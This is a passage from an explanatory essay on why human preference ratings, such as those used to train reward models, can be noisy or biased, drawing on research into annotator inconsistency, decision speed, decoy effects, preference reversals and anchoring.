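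Individuals were about equally inconsistent about the app and the reactor. For the app, their differences nearly cancelled out, as noise should. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and asking more people the same two questions would not remove that gap. It counts as bias only if the requests really are equally dangerous, and a single researcher made that judgment. (How wording shifts ratings is a larger subject, which the section on the form of the question takes up.)

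Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the causes of this inconsistency in the 44 PRISM cases where one person gave the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting. They attributed 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task. In one, the chatbot had only repeated the user's question, and the annotator rated it 47 once and 1 another time. The last case was a real but unsettled opinion.

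The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

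### Do erratic annotators err in one direction?

In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, and inconsistency correlated −0.65 with the average harm rating. Symmetric random error should make an annotator's ratings more scattered without changing their average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Dropping the inconsistent annotators would therefore raise the average harm rating, however many ratings a developer collected.

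That conclusion depends on how they measured inconsistency, and they did not use the 15-point rule. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm, then compared the variation in a person's ratings within a theme with the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means her ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Most annotators were below 1 on average, so their ratings had some structure.

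But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about avoiding self-injury and 95 to a request that encourages it will have a higher ratio and a lower average than one who gives both 95. The first annotator may be reading more carefully. The ends of the scale could also contribute, because someone who thinks a request deserves 95 can overrate it by only 5 points but underrate it by 95. Careless ratings of very harmful requests will therefore lower the average even if the person doesn't tend to be lenient. The correlation is good evidence against symmetric error around a shared value, but much weaker evidence that inconsistent people are wrongly lenient.

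The researchers also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. According to the appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts, since 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms is about that share. If so, removing the inconsistent half flips about 11% of verdicts. These flips show only that the verdict depends on who votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

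They also answer two objections. One is that a richer noise model could account for the inconsistency, for example by giving each annotator her own rationality parameter. They accept that such models exist, and that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they argue that a developer should exclude non-attitudes, ask again about constructed preferences and fix confusing tasks, and that a single noise parameter can't show which of these is needed. This seems right, although a low rationality parameter would already reduce the influence of an erratic annotator's ratings, which is much of what excluding them achieves.

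The other objection is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. But attention checks catch people who are careless throughout, and can easily miss someone who reads difficult questions properly and hurries through greetings. Such a person would produce many of the same inconsistencies.

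### Values that drift between choices

Researchers can also use repeated choices to test whether errors are independent between occasions, as the noisy-choice model assumes. In one experiment, 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Some pairs appeared twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two appearances were close together. If utilities were fixed and errors were independent, the interval between appearances would not affect how often people repeated their choice.

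A later analysis of these choices assumed that each choice raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents. The updated values predicted later choices better than the original prices did, and adding the original prices did not detectably improve the predictions. But choosing may not have caused the change. For example, someone who craves salt for ten minutes will choose crisps several times and then stop. A model in which people's thoughts about a snack carry over from one choice to the next also produced the same pattern.

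Psychologists have long reported that people rate an option higher after choosing it and the alternative lower after rejecting it. Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that a statistical artefact can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose someone values one snack at 60 and another at 50, but random errors lead her to rate both at 55. She then chooses the one she values more. When she rates them again with fresh errors, the ratings will on average be 60 and 50. The gap grows from 0 to 10 only because her choice reflected a difference that the first ratings had hidden.

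Researchers can check for the artefact by having another group rate everything twice before choosing, since a choice cannot affect earlier ratings. The analysis of the 210 choices instead ran its updating rule backwards, from the last choice to the first. The direction would not have mattered if the snacks' values had been fixed, but the backward version fitted worse.

*Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023) measured values during the choice itself. Its 178 participants rated 100 snacks, chose one snack from each of 50 pairs, then rated all the snacks again. One group also rated both snacks in each pair just before clicking on the one they preferred. In those ratings, the chosen snack's lead over the other was 4.0 points out of 100 larger than in the first ratings. In the final ratings, it was only 2.1 points larger than in the first.

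For another group, the snack they rated higher counted as their choice, and the gap grew by 6.5 points before falling back. Random error probably inflated that figure, because a snack rated too high by chance was also more likely to count as chosen. Lee and Holyoak also report that the more the gap grew during the choice, the more it shrank afterwards, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.43 in the two groups. But random error in the middle rating would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.5, because an error that increases the first change reduces the second by the same amount.

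Lee and Holyoak used simulations to rule out the artefact as an explanation for the lasting change. In their data, about 9% of choices contradicted the first ratings but agreed with the final ones, while 6% did the opposite. If values were fixed and both sets of ratings equally noisy, these two figures should be the same. Some of the difference could come from people rating more carefully with practice, but it would also arise if they were still working out how much they liked each snack while they chose.

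## How a first reaction turns into a considered answer

If people are still working out how much they like two snacks while they choose between them, their answer depends partly on when they stop. Psychologists use a mathematical description of this process, called the diffusion model, to explain both what people choose and how long they take. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the underlying method in 1945 to decide between two hypotheses using noisy data. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff adapted it to fit people's choices and reaction times.

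Suppose a viewer is choosing between lectures A and B, and A is better for her. As she considers them, the evidence for A over B adds up to a running total X, which starts at zero. Over a short time dt, X changes by v dt plus a random amount with mean zero and variance dt. The drift v, the average rate at which evidence favours A, equals the utility gap between the lectures. She chooses A when X reaches a threshold a, and B when X reaches −a. The threshold is high for a cautious viewer and low for a hurried one.

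Her chance P of choosing A follows from a useful fact about the quantity exp(−2vX). Its average never changes, because the drift lowers it by exactly as much as the random fluctuations raise it. It starts at 1, and it ends at exp(−2va) if she chooses A and exp(2va) if she chooses B, so

1 = P exp(−2va) + (1 − P) exp(2va)

which gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

This is the noisy-choice model with β = 2a, so the rationality parameter measures how much evidence a person waits for. If v is 0.5, people choose the better lecture 62%, 73% and 88% of the time at thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2. Haste only adds noise here, since people choose the better lecture more often than not at every threshold, and it can be identified from enough hurried choices.

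Collecting hurried choices may be a reasonable use of time. The average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(va), so raising the threshold from 1 to 2 makes each choice take 3.3 times as long. A site could collect three hurried choices with independent errors in slightly less time than one cautious choice takes. The majority of the three would be right 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the cautious choice.

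Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, tested whether drift behaves like a utility gap. In one of the experiments they analysed, people had learned how often each of six symbols paid a reward, from 20% to 80% of the time, and then chose between every pair. The estimated drift rose in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities. The model fitted less well when both options were good, because people then chose faster than it predicted. (Decision times also carry information about how strongly people prefer what they choose, which is the subject of Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*.)

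Drift can also depend on how the options appear side by side. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 people seven pairs of numbers in quick succession and asked which side had the higher average. Every condition used the same two sets of numbers, but people were more accurate when the numbers within each pair were close in size. The pairing would make no difference if people worked out a value for each side separately and then compared the two.

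### A head start for the worse lecture

Now suppose the viewer leans towards B before she has weighed anything, perhaps because she recognises the speaker in the thumbnail. The running total starts at z = −0.5 instead of zero. The average of exp(−2vX) still doesn't change, but it now starts at exp(−2vz), and the chance of choosing A becomes

P = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

With v = 0.5 as before, the results are:

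| Threshold | Average time, neutral start | A's share, neutral start | A's share, head start for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 62% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 73% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 7.7 | 98% | 97% |

At a threshold of 1, the majority of choices go to the worse lecture. At a threshold of 2, the same viewer with the same head start chooses the better lecture 79% of the time. Haste has reversed the majority, although her utilities and the noise in the evidence are the same in both cases. The switch comes at a threshold of about 1.08. (At 0.5 she has reached the threshold for B before she begins.)

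As with any bias, more data would not correct the error. A learning system that applied the noisy-choice model with β = 1 to enough choices made at a threshold of 1 would estimate that B is better by 0.18.

A head start does this damage only if it consistently favours the same lecture. Suppose the viewer leans towards whichever lecture is on the left, and the site shuffles the positions. At a threshold of 1, she chooses A 90% of the time when it is on the left and 45.5% when it is on the right, or 68% overall. Shuffling turns this bias into noise, but it can't do the same for a bias caused by a lecture's thumbnail, because the thumbnail moves with the lecture.

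More time also helps only if the bias is in the starting point. If the viewer keeps counting an engaging speaker as evidence for B while watching, the bias affects the drift. With a drift of −0.3 instead of 0.5, the viewer chooses A 35% of the time at a threshold of 1 and only 23% at a threshold of 2, which is one way deliberation can make ratings worse.

Neither version describes the student with the history thesis well. She gets evidence about the lecture's accuracy only when she opens the sources, so the drift changes direction partway through. The diffusion model with a constant drift suits choices where all the relevant information is already on the screen.

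### What happens when people have to hurry

Experimenters can look for head starts by hurrying people. If everyone starts from neutral, haste should bring each person's chance of choosing either option closer to 50%. Chen and Krajbich found the opposite in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (2018). Their 102 participants made 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger, such as whether to take 95 and leave 18 or take 85 and leave 21. They had two seconds per choice in one block, had to wait ten seconds before choosing in another, and could take as long as they liked in the rest.

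Under time pressure, people who were usually selfish became more selfish, and usually generous people became more generous. Having to wait made selfish people less selfish. It also seemed to make generous people less generous, but that change was small enough to be chance. The effect of waiting is weaker evidence than the effect of time pressure, because Chen and Krajbich sorted people by their unhurried choices, and anyone who scores as extreme partly by luck will tend to look more moderate when measured again. Luck of this kind can't explain why people became more extreme under time pressure.

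Chen and Krajbich then estimated each person's starting point from the unhurried choices alone. The scale runs from 0, the threshold for the generous option, to 1, the threshold for the selfish option, and 0.5 is neutral. People who were more selfish in a hurry than after a wait started at 0.56 on average, and those who were more generous in a hurry started at 0.45. The starting points therefore helped to predict how people would respond to time limits.

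These head starts mostly favoured what the person usually preferred, so haste exaggerated preferences more than it reversed them. But a usual preference can be wrong in a particular case. Under the model, a viewer who has liked nearly everything on a channel is most likely to make a mistake when she quickly rates one of its rare bad lectures. Such habits seem to form easily. Desai and Krajbich (2020), in *Decomposing categorical and item-specific preferences using sequential sampling models*, report that starting-point biases grew over time when the options on one side were consistently better, and shrank when the two sides were equally attractive.

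Haste could also increase the influence of whatever people notice first. In the experiments of *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, the first information participants looked at influenced their generosity more when they were short of time. On a lecture site, people would probably look first at the title or the thumbnail.

If haste pushes different people in different directions, its average effect may be close to zero. In the first study of *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, time pressure reduced generous choices from 41.1% to 36.5%, but neither of two replications found this drop. In a larger study, reported in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, about 1,500 people gave moral judgments and stated their moral values, either within a time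 limit or after a compulsory delay. The difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero. However, people with a ten-second limit took 7.1 seconds on average, which is longer than a thumbs-up usually takes. Null results like these are reassuring if only the average opinion matters, but they provide little evidence about whether a hurried rating represents the person who gave it.

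Haste sometimes pushes most people's answers in the same direction. *Rushing towards virtue* randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer a questionnaire quickly or slowly, and those who had to answer quickly gave more socially desirable responses. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2017) found that describing the same gamble in terms of gains or losses changed people's choices more under time pressure.

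It is harder to establish how haste changes the decision process. The diffusion model usually represents time pressure as a lower threshold with the same drift rate. But *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, which uses a related model, found both lower thresholds and higher drift rates. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* re-examines a study that reported lower thresholds for difficult choices, and argues that fitting the wrong model can produce such a pattern. The worked example above therefore shows how haste can reverse a majority, but not how often this happens on real sites.

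### Fast ratings and extreme ratings

People who rate quickly tend to give more extreme ratings. *Quicker, extremer* analysed ratings of 120 faces by 11,481 adults in 45 countries, and found that response time helped predict how extreme a rating was. Rating quickly may make people exaggerate. If so, a developer should discount fast ratings.

In *Effects of Expectation and Speed on Moral Decision-Making*, Ma (2024) tested how a time limit affects moral ratings. Thirty students rated 160 photographs from −10 (very immoral) to +10 (very moral), with a two-second limit for half of them. The limit cut the average response time from about 2.8 seconds to 1.2. The average distance of ratings from zero went from 5.4 to 5.2 for moral images and from 5.3 to 5.7 for immoral ones. Neither change was statistically significant, though a sample of thirty is too small to rule out a small effect. Later experiments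 with a more balanced set of photographs and with pictures of food also found no significant effect.

Without a time limit, however, people gave faster and more extreme ratings to the images they found easy to judge. The diffusion model predicts a similar pattern for choices. With a threshold of 1, the average decision takes 0.92 units of time at a drift of 0.5 and 0.48 units at a drift of 2. Stronger evidence makes choices both faster and more lopsided, so speed and extremeness go together even though neither causes the other. Discarding the fastest ratings as careless could therefore remove some of people's firmest opinions.

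Expectations can change a rating even when people aren't rushed. In another of Ma's experiments, a cue before each photograph predicted whether it would be moral or immoral, and ratings of neutral photographs moved in the predicted direction. A head start toward one answer should matter most for neutral photographs, because the evidence in them hardly favours either answer.

### A bias that takes a few seconds to appear

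Suppose a shop sells a small can of petrol and a large one that costs more. The shop then adds a third can, which is the same size as the small one but more expensive. Nobody should want the third can, but adding it tends to make people choose the first can more often and the large one less often, because the first now looks like a bargain. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. They call the cheap small can the target, the large can the competitor and the expensive small can the decoy. Under the noisy-choice model, this effect should not occur, because adding an option should not change the odds between the other two.

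In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) tracked the effect second by second. They gave 111 people in Grenoble a budget for buying petrol and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Each screen showed the quantity and price of every offer but not the price per litre. Participants had 20 seconds and could change their choice as often as they liked. A computer then picked one of those seconds at random, and the offer selected at that moment counted. If someone had not yet selected anything, the computer chose for them. Participants therefore had an incentive to select a decent offer straight away and improve on it later.

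The target's lead over the competitor peaked at about 25 percentage points in the first few seconds, then fell to nearly zero. People first clicked after about five seconds on average, and those who changed their minds did so after about nine. Most of the fall came from these changes of mind, and some came from more accurate participants, who made their first choice later and showed less of the bias. In a second experiment with 198 people, almost none of them students, the lead fell to about a third of its peak.

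In the first experiment, the effect did not fade when the target and competitor cost the same per litre. People revise towards the cheaper offer, and neither was cheaper here. In the second experiment, however, the effect rose and fell even at equal prices, so the evidence for this exception is mixed. Where this exception holds, the bias costs the buyer nothing, but a learning system would still record a preference for the target that she doesn't have. That could matter for a recommender choosing among many lectures of almost equal merit.

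The attraction effect takes time to build up, presumably because people need a moment to notice that the decoy is worse than the target. A simple head start cannot explain this, because it would influence the fastest choices most. In experiments with strict deadlines that Gaudeul and Crosetto cite, Trueblood and colleagues found that the effect grew as the deadline rose from one second to five, and Pettibone found that it grew between two seconds and eight. A choice made in one second may therefore show less of this bias than one made in five.

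Gaudeul and Crosetto explain the later fall in the attraction effect with a model in which the options race to a threshold. All three options compete in the first race. The winner then races the runner-up. The decoy is usually absent from this second race, so the comparison that favoured the target is gone. In a simulation with illustrative settings, the target wins 54% of first choices and the competitor 42%. After revisions, the shares are 52% and 47%. The model reproduces the direction of the change, but when fitted to the experiments it produces a smaller attraction effect than people showed.

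The payment rule may have exaggerated both the rise and the fall, since it rewarded a rough first choice followed by a correction. Gaudeul and Crosetto acknowledge this but consider it a minor concern. A larger problem is that petrol has a best price per litre, which anyone can calculate, while a preference between two lectures may have no such answer. Viewers also have little reason to reconsider a click. If they choose after five seconds and move on, the site records their choice when the bias is near its peak, before any correction.

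### How often the first answer survives

In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) found that many people who eventually solved a well-known puzzle had also got it right the first time. In the puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Participants first answered under a deadline while holding a pattern in memory, then answered again without a time limit.

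This finding can be true even when most first answers are wrong. Suppose 20 people out of 100 are right both times, 10 correct themselves and 70 are wrong both times. Two-thirds of the correct final answers were then correct from the start, but 80 of the 100 first answers were wrong. How closely the total from quick ratings matches the considered total depends on how many people change their minds in each direction. If 60 of 100 viewers like a lecture at first, and 15 of them later turn against it while 15 others start to like it, the total is unchanged. If 15 turn against it and nobody else starts to like it, only 45 still like it, which is no longer a majority.

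Evans and colleagues recorded fast and slow answers from the same people to see whether a program could learn to predict the slow ones. More than 800 people contributed about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In the Fermi task, they estimated the probability that a statement such as "the weight of a blue whale is under 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, then could revise their answer during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. In the Politifact task, they used a search engine to judge claims by American politicians and journalists, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

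Fast answers were often 50%, then moved towards either 0 or 100% as people had more time. Confident fast answers were less likely to change. So in many cases, answering quickly left people undecided rather than pushing them towards the wrong answer. But a thumbs-up button can't record 50%, so a slight initial leaning may determine whether an undecided person presses it.

The researchers tested several prediction methods, sometimes with all the slow answers in the training data and sometimes with slow answers for only about 3% of the cases. They measured the average squared difference between predicted and actual slow answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower numbers are better:

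| Method | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, 3% | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Copy people who answered similarly | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Find hidden patterns across people and questions (SVD) | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
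| Know the truth and predict it with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Know the truth and predict people's average answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

When trained on all the slow answers, the best method had 29% less error on Fermi questions and 10% less on Politifact claims than always predicting 50%. When trained on only 3% of the slow answers, it achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. The fast answers may have helped make up for the missing slow ones, but the table doesn't include a method trained on the few slow answers alone, so we can't tell how much the fast ones contributed. Evans and colleagues also removed the person's own fast answer in about 80% of test cases, so the programs had to rely mostly on other people's answers. We can therefore learn little from the results about how well a person's first reaction predicts her own later view.

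Predicting that everyone would be certain of the truth was worse than always predicting 50%, because many people were still unsure or mistaken after several minutes. Similarly, a program that can identify accurate lectures can't necessarily predict what a particular viewer would conclude after checking them.

Evans and colleagues say their data are probably not a good test of predicting slow judgments. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than hoped. People could stop whenever they liked and had little reason to continue if a question was obvious or hopeless. They answered many easy questions with 95% to 100% confidence and many hard ones with 50% to 55%. Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise, partly because half of the participants answered about five questions or fewer. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the programs could not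 learn which kinds of question mislead people at first.

Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work slightly improves the answer. People spent at most eight minutes on a Politifact answer, compared with the five hours the student spent on her lecture. Both tasks also had true answers, so they measured beliefs and not preferences. The team also tried a task closer to preference, which asked researchers how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but volunteers supplied too few ratings to analyse.

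## How the form of the question changes the rating

Even with unlimited time, people may rank two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing or scoring each. Psychologists first demonstrated this with bets.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Over six pairs, the answers divided as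 follows:

| | Priced the safer bet higher | Priced the riskier bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. The opposite happened in only 3.1% of cases. Careless answers always produce some contradictions, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why nearly all of these went the same way.

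They checked whether unreliable answers could explain this. Suppose that students truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases, and that they misreport their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If a and b are the shares in the top row of the table and c and d those in the bottom row, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The students' answers give 0.295, but p(1 − p) can never be more than 0.25. The model comes closest when p = 0.5, and then the two kinds of reversal should be equally common.

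Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a later experiment with real money and 14 students, whom they coached one at a time. The predicted reversal occurred in 32% of cases and the opposite one in 5%. One student chose the safer bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for the riskier bet were noisy, but their average of 567 is still more than the safer bet could pay.

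Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas. David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to disappear with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted in their 1979 experiments. Markets may weaken it. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether still saw reversals in the first round of an auction, but Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether with making reversals less common.

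Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the larger the riskier bet's prize was compared with the safer bet's, the more often people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but prize size was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices.

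### What noisier pricing can explain

The test with p assumed that people misreport both preferences equally often, but it allowed pricing to be noisier than choosing. That difference alone can make one kind of reversal more common. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the safer bet, and people misreport their preference 5% of the time when choosing and 30% of the time when pricing. Then 77% will choose the safer bet, but only 62% will price it higher. The predicted reversal occurs in 23.5% of cases and the opposite one in 8.5%, even though the errors don't favour either bet. This happens because errors move both shares towards 50%, and more errors move the pricing share further.

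*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to two existing datasets of 323 and 424 experiments. In 70–80% of the experiments, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing. But when the researchers allowed for noise and for differences between people, they found that 80–90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

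Such tests have little power to detect instability. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations and assumed bell-shaped distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, though they note that a rejection could also mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong. The direction varied, and in about half of the groups people were more cautious when valuing than when choosing. So the form of the question probably matters, but it does not always favour the same kind of option.

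Symmetric noise cannot make someone who usually chooses the safer of two bets usually price the riskier one higher. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, could check for this pattern because they asked 184 people the same questions repeatedly. The safer bet was an 80% chance of £12 and the riskier one a 25% chance of £50. Participants chose between the two eight times and stated a value for each four times. The researchers also inferred a second set of values from repeated choices between each bet and sums from £4 to £11.

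| How the bets were valued | Safer bet | Riskier bet | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from choices | £8.18 | £6.55 | 12 people | 1 person |
| Stated directly | £8.87 | £18.32 | 117 people | 1 person |

Of the 117 people, 102 chose the safer bet all eight times. Of those 102, 85 valued the riskier bet at more than £12, the most the safer one could pay. These 85 people were not choosing at random, and their valuations were heavily biased towards the riskier bet compared with their choices.

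Even so, noise may help cause the bias. People's repeated valuations of the riskier bet had an average standard deviation of £4.32, compared with £0.88 for the safer one, and a valuation of the riskier bet has far more room to be too high than too low. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose a model in which people who find it hard to compare a bet with a list of prices settle near the middle of the list. In this model, difficulty biases valuations but only adds noise to choices between two options. The model also implies that reversals disappear if people value bets in probabilities instead of money, and in the paper's experiments the overall pattern did disappear.

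If star ratings work the same way, they will penalise good lectures that are hard to judge. Suppose a technical lecture deserves 4.6 stars, but unsure viewers move halfway towards three and give it 3.8. An easy lecture that deserves 4.0 gets 4.0. The easy lecture will have the higher average however many people rate them. Under the model, though, most direct choices between the two would favour the technical one.

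### Rated alone or side by side

Viewers usually give stars to one item at a time, whereas a comparison shows them two. Hsee (1998) found that people can rank items differently when they see them separately than when they see them together. One set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set were willing to pay more for the smaller set, but people who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one.

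Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that people who judge an option by itself rely on what is easy to judge instead of what is important. Anyone can see that a broken plate is a flaw, but few people know whether 31 pieces is a lot. In an earlier experiment, Hsee used two music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary gave the most weight to the condition of the cover, while people who saw both gave the most weight to the number of entries.

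Since the averages reverse, at least one of the two methods must be biased. For the dinnerware, the separate valuation is clearly biased, because a buyer could throw the broken pieces away and still have seven extra.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), their summary, reports that the lesser option again did better when people judged the options separately, by 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original studies. The evidence that people prefer the better option when they see both side by side was weaker, so it is safer to conclude that separate ratings can mislead than that comparisons correct them.

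Comparisons should still help a student judge whether a lecture is accurate. A student who watches one history lecture may not know whether its dates are right. If she watches two that give different dates for the same event, she knows that at least one is wrong.

But comparisons can also exaggerate differences. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argued that people who see two outcomes side by side overestimate how differently they would feel about them. For example, they may expect to be much happier selling 160 copies of a book than selling 80, although someone who sold 160 would have no other result to compare it with. A replication by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, confirmed this for differences in quantity, but its results were mixed overall. A viewer comparing two recordings might likewise choose the one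 with a slightly sharper picture, though she would have enjoyed either equally on its own. So comparisons are more useful for judging accuracy, which matters even when people don't notice it, than for judging qualities that matter only when people notice them.

### Paying for 2,000 birds or 200,000

People often find a quantity hard to judge when they have nothing to compare it with. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups of shoppers how much they would pay to prevent either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Economists call this weak response to quantity insensitivity to scope.

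Random error can hide a modest difference but not a very large one. If individual answers had a standard deviation of $150 and each group had 400 people, a survey would miss a true difference of $20 about half the time. It would almost never miss a tenfold difference.

People may have been picturing a single oil-soaked bird, or paying for the satisfaction of helping. They may also have had no way to tell whether 20,000 birds is a lot. Proportions are easier to judge than absolute numbers. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found in 1997 that people gave more support to a health programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 than to one that would save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

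Economists still disagree about how general the problem is. Surveys like this one help to set the compensation that companies owe for environmental damage, and Exxon sponsored some of the early studies after its 1989 oil spill in Alaska. Critics of the surveys, including the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, claimed that few others had tested for insensitivity by asking separate groups about different amounts. Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30 such tests, and that many found people would pay more for a larger benefit. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and the results of their main analysis were ambiguous. Whitehead (2024) defended his criticism of a later study by Desvousges and two colleagues, who had charged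 that the criticism contained a dozen mistakes.

No one knows how much more people should pay to save more birds. The axioms of rational choice don't require anyone to value 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000, or even twice as much. Someone who only wants the ponds covered could consistently pay $80 in every case. But it is hard to believe that most people, if they thought about it, would value another 198,000 birds at $8.

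The same could happen with errors in a lecture. If viewers mark a lecture down for misleading them at all, one with ten errors may get about as many stars as one with a single error. The stars could then be used to identify bad lectures, but not to rank them properly.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Valuations can also respond sensibly to quality and still depend on something irrelevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy each of several products for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of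 two wines.

Consistent ratings are weak evidence that the ratings are right. Any one student's offers rank the products sensibly, and she would probably make similar offers if asked again, so someone who saw only her offers would find nothing wrong with them. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* suggests that preferences are malleable until a person's first decision, which then becomes "imprinted" and guides later ones.

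Ariely and colleagues report that the effect of arbitrary numbers on how people value a product does not fade with experience of it and extends beyond cash prices. The size of the effect is less certain, because in 2012 Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found a much weaker one on what people would pay for ordinary goods.

How much an anchor distorts a ranking depends on whether it is tied to the buyer or to the item. A buyer's social security number has nothing to do with the keyboard, so the effects of high and low numbers roughly cancel out across many buyers, though asking one buyer again would not remove the effect of hers. If her number raises all her offers by the same proportion, it also leaves the order of the products unchanged. But a site that shows "4.6 stars" beside one lecture and "3.1 stars" beside another gives every viewer the same two anchors. If viewers' ratings move towards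 those anchors, as earlier research on displayed predictions suggests, an early lead could persist however many people rate the lectures.

### Ratings from memory

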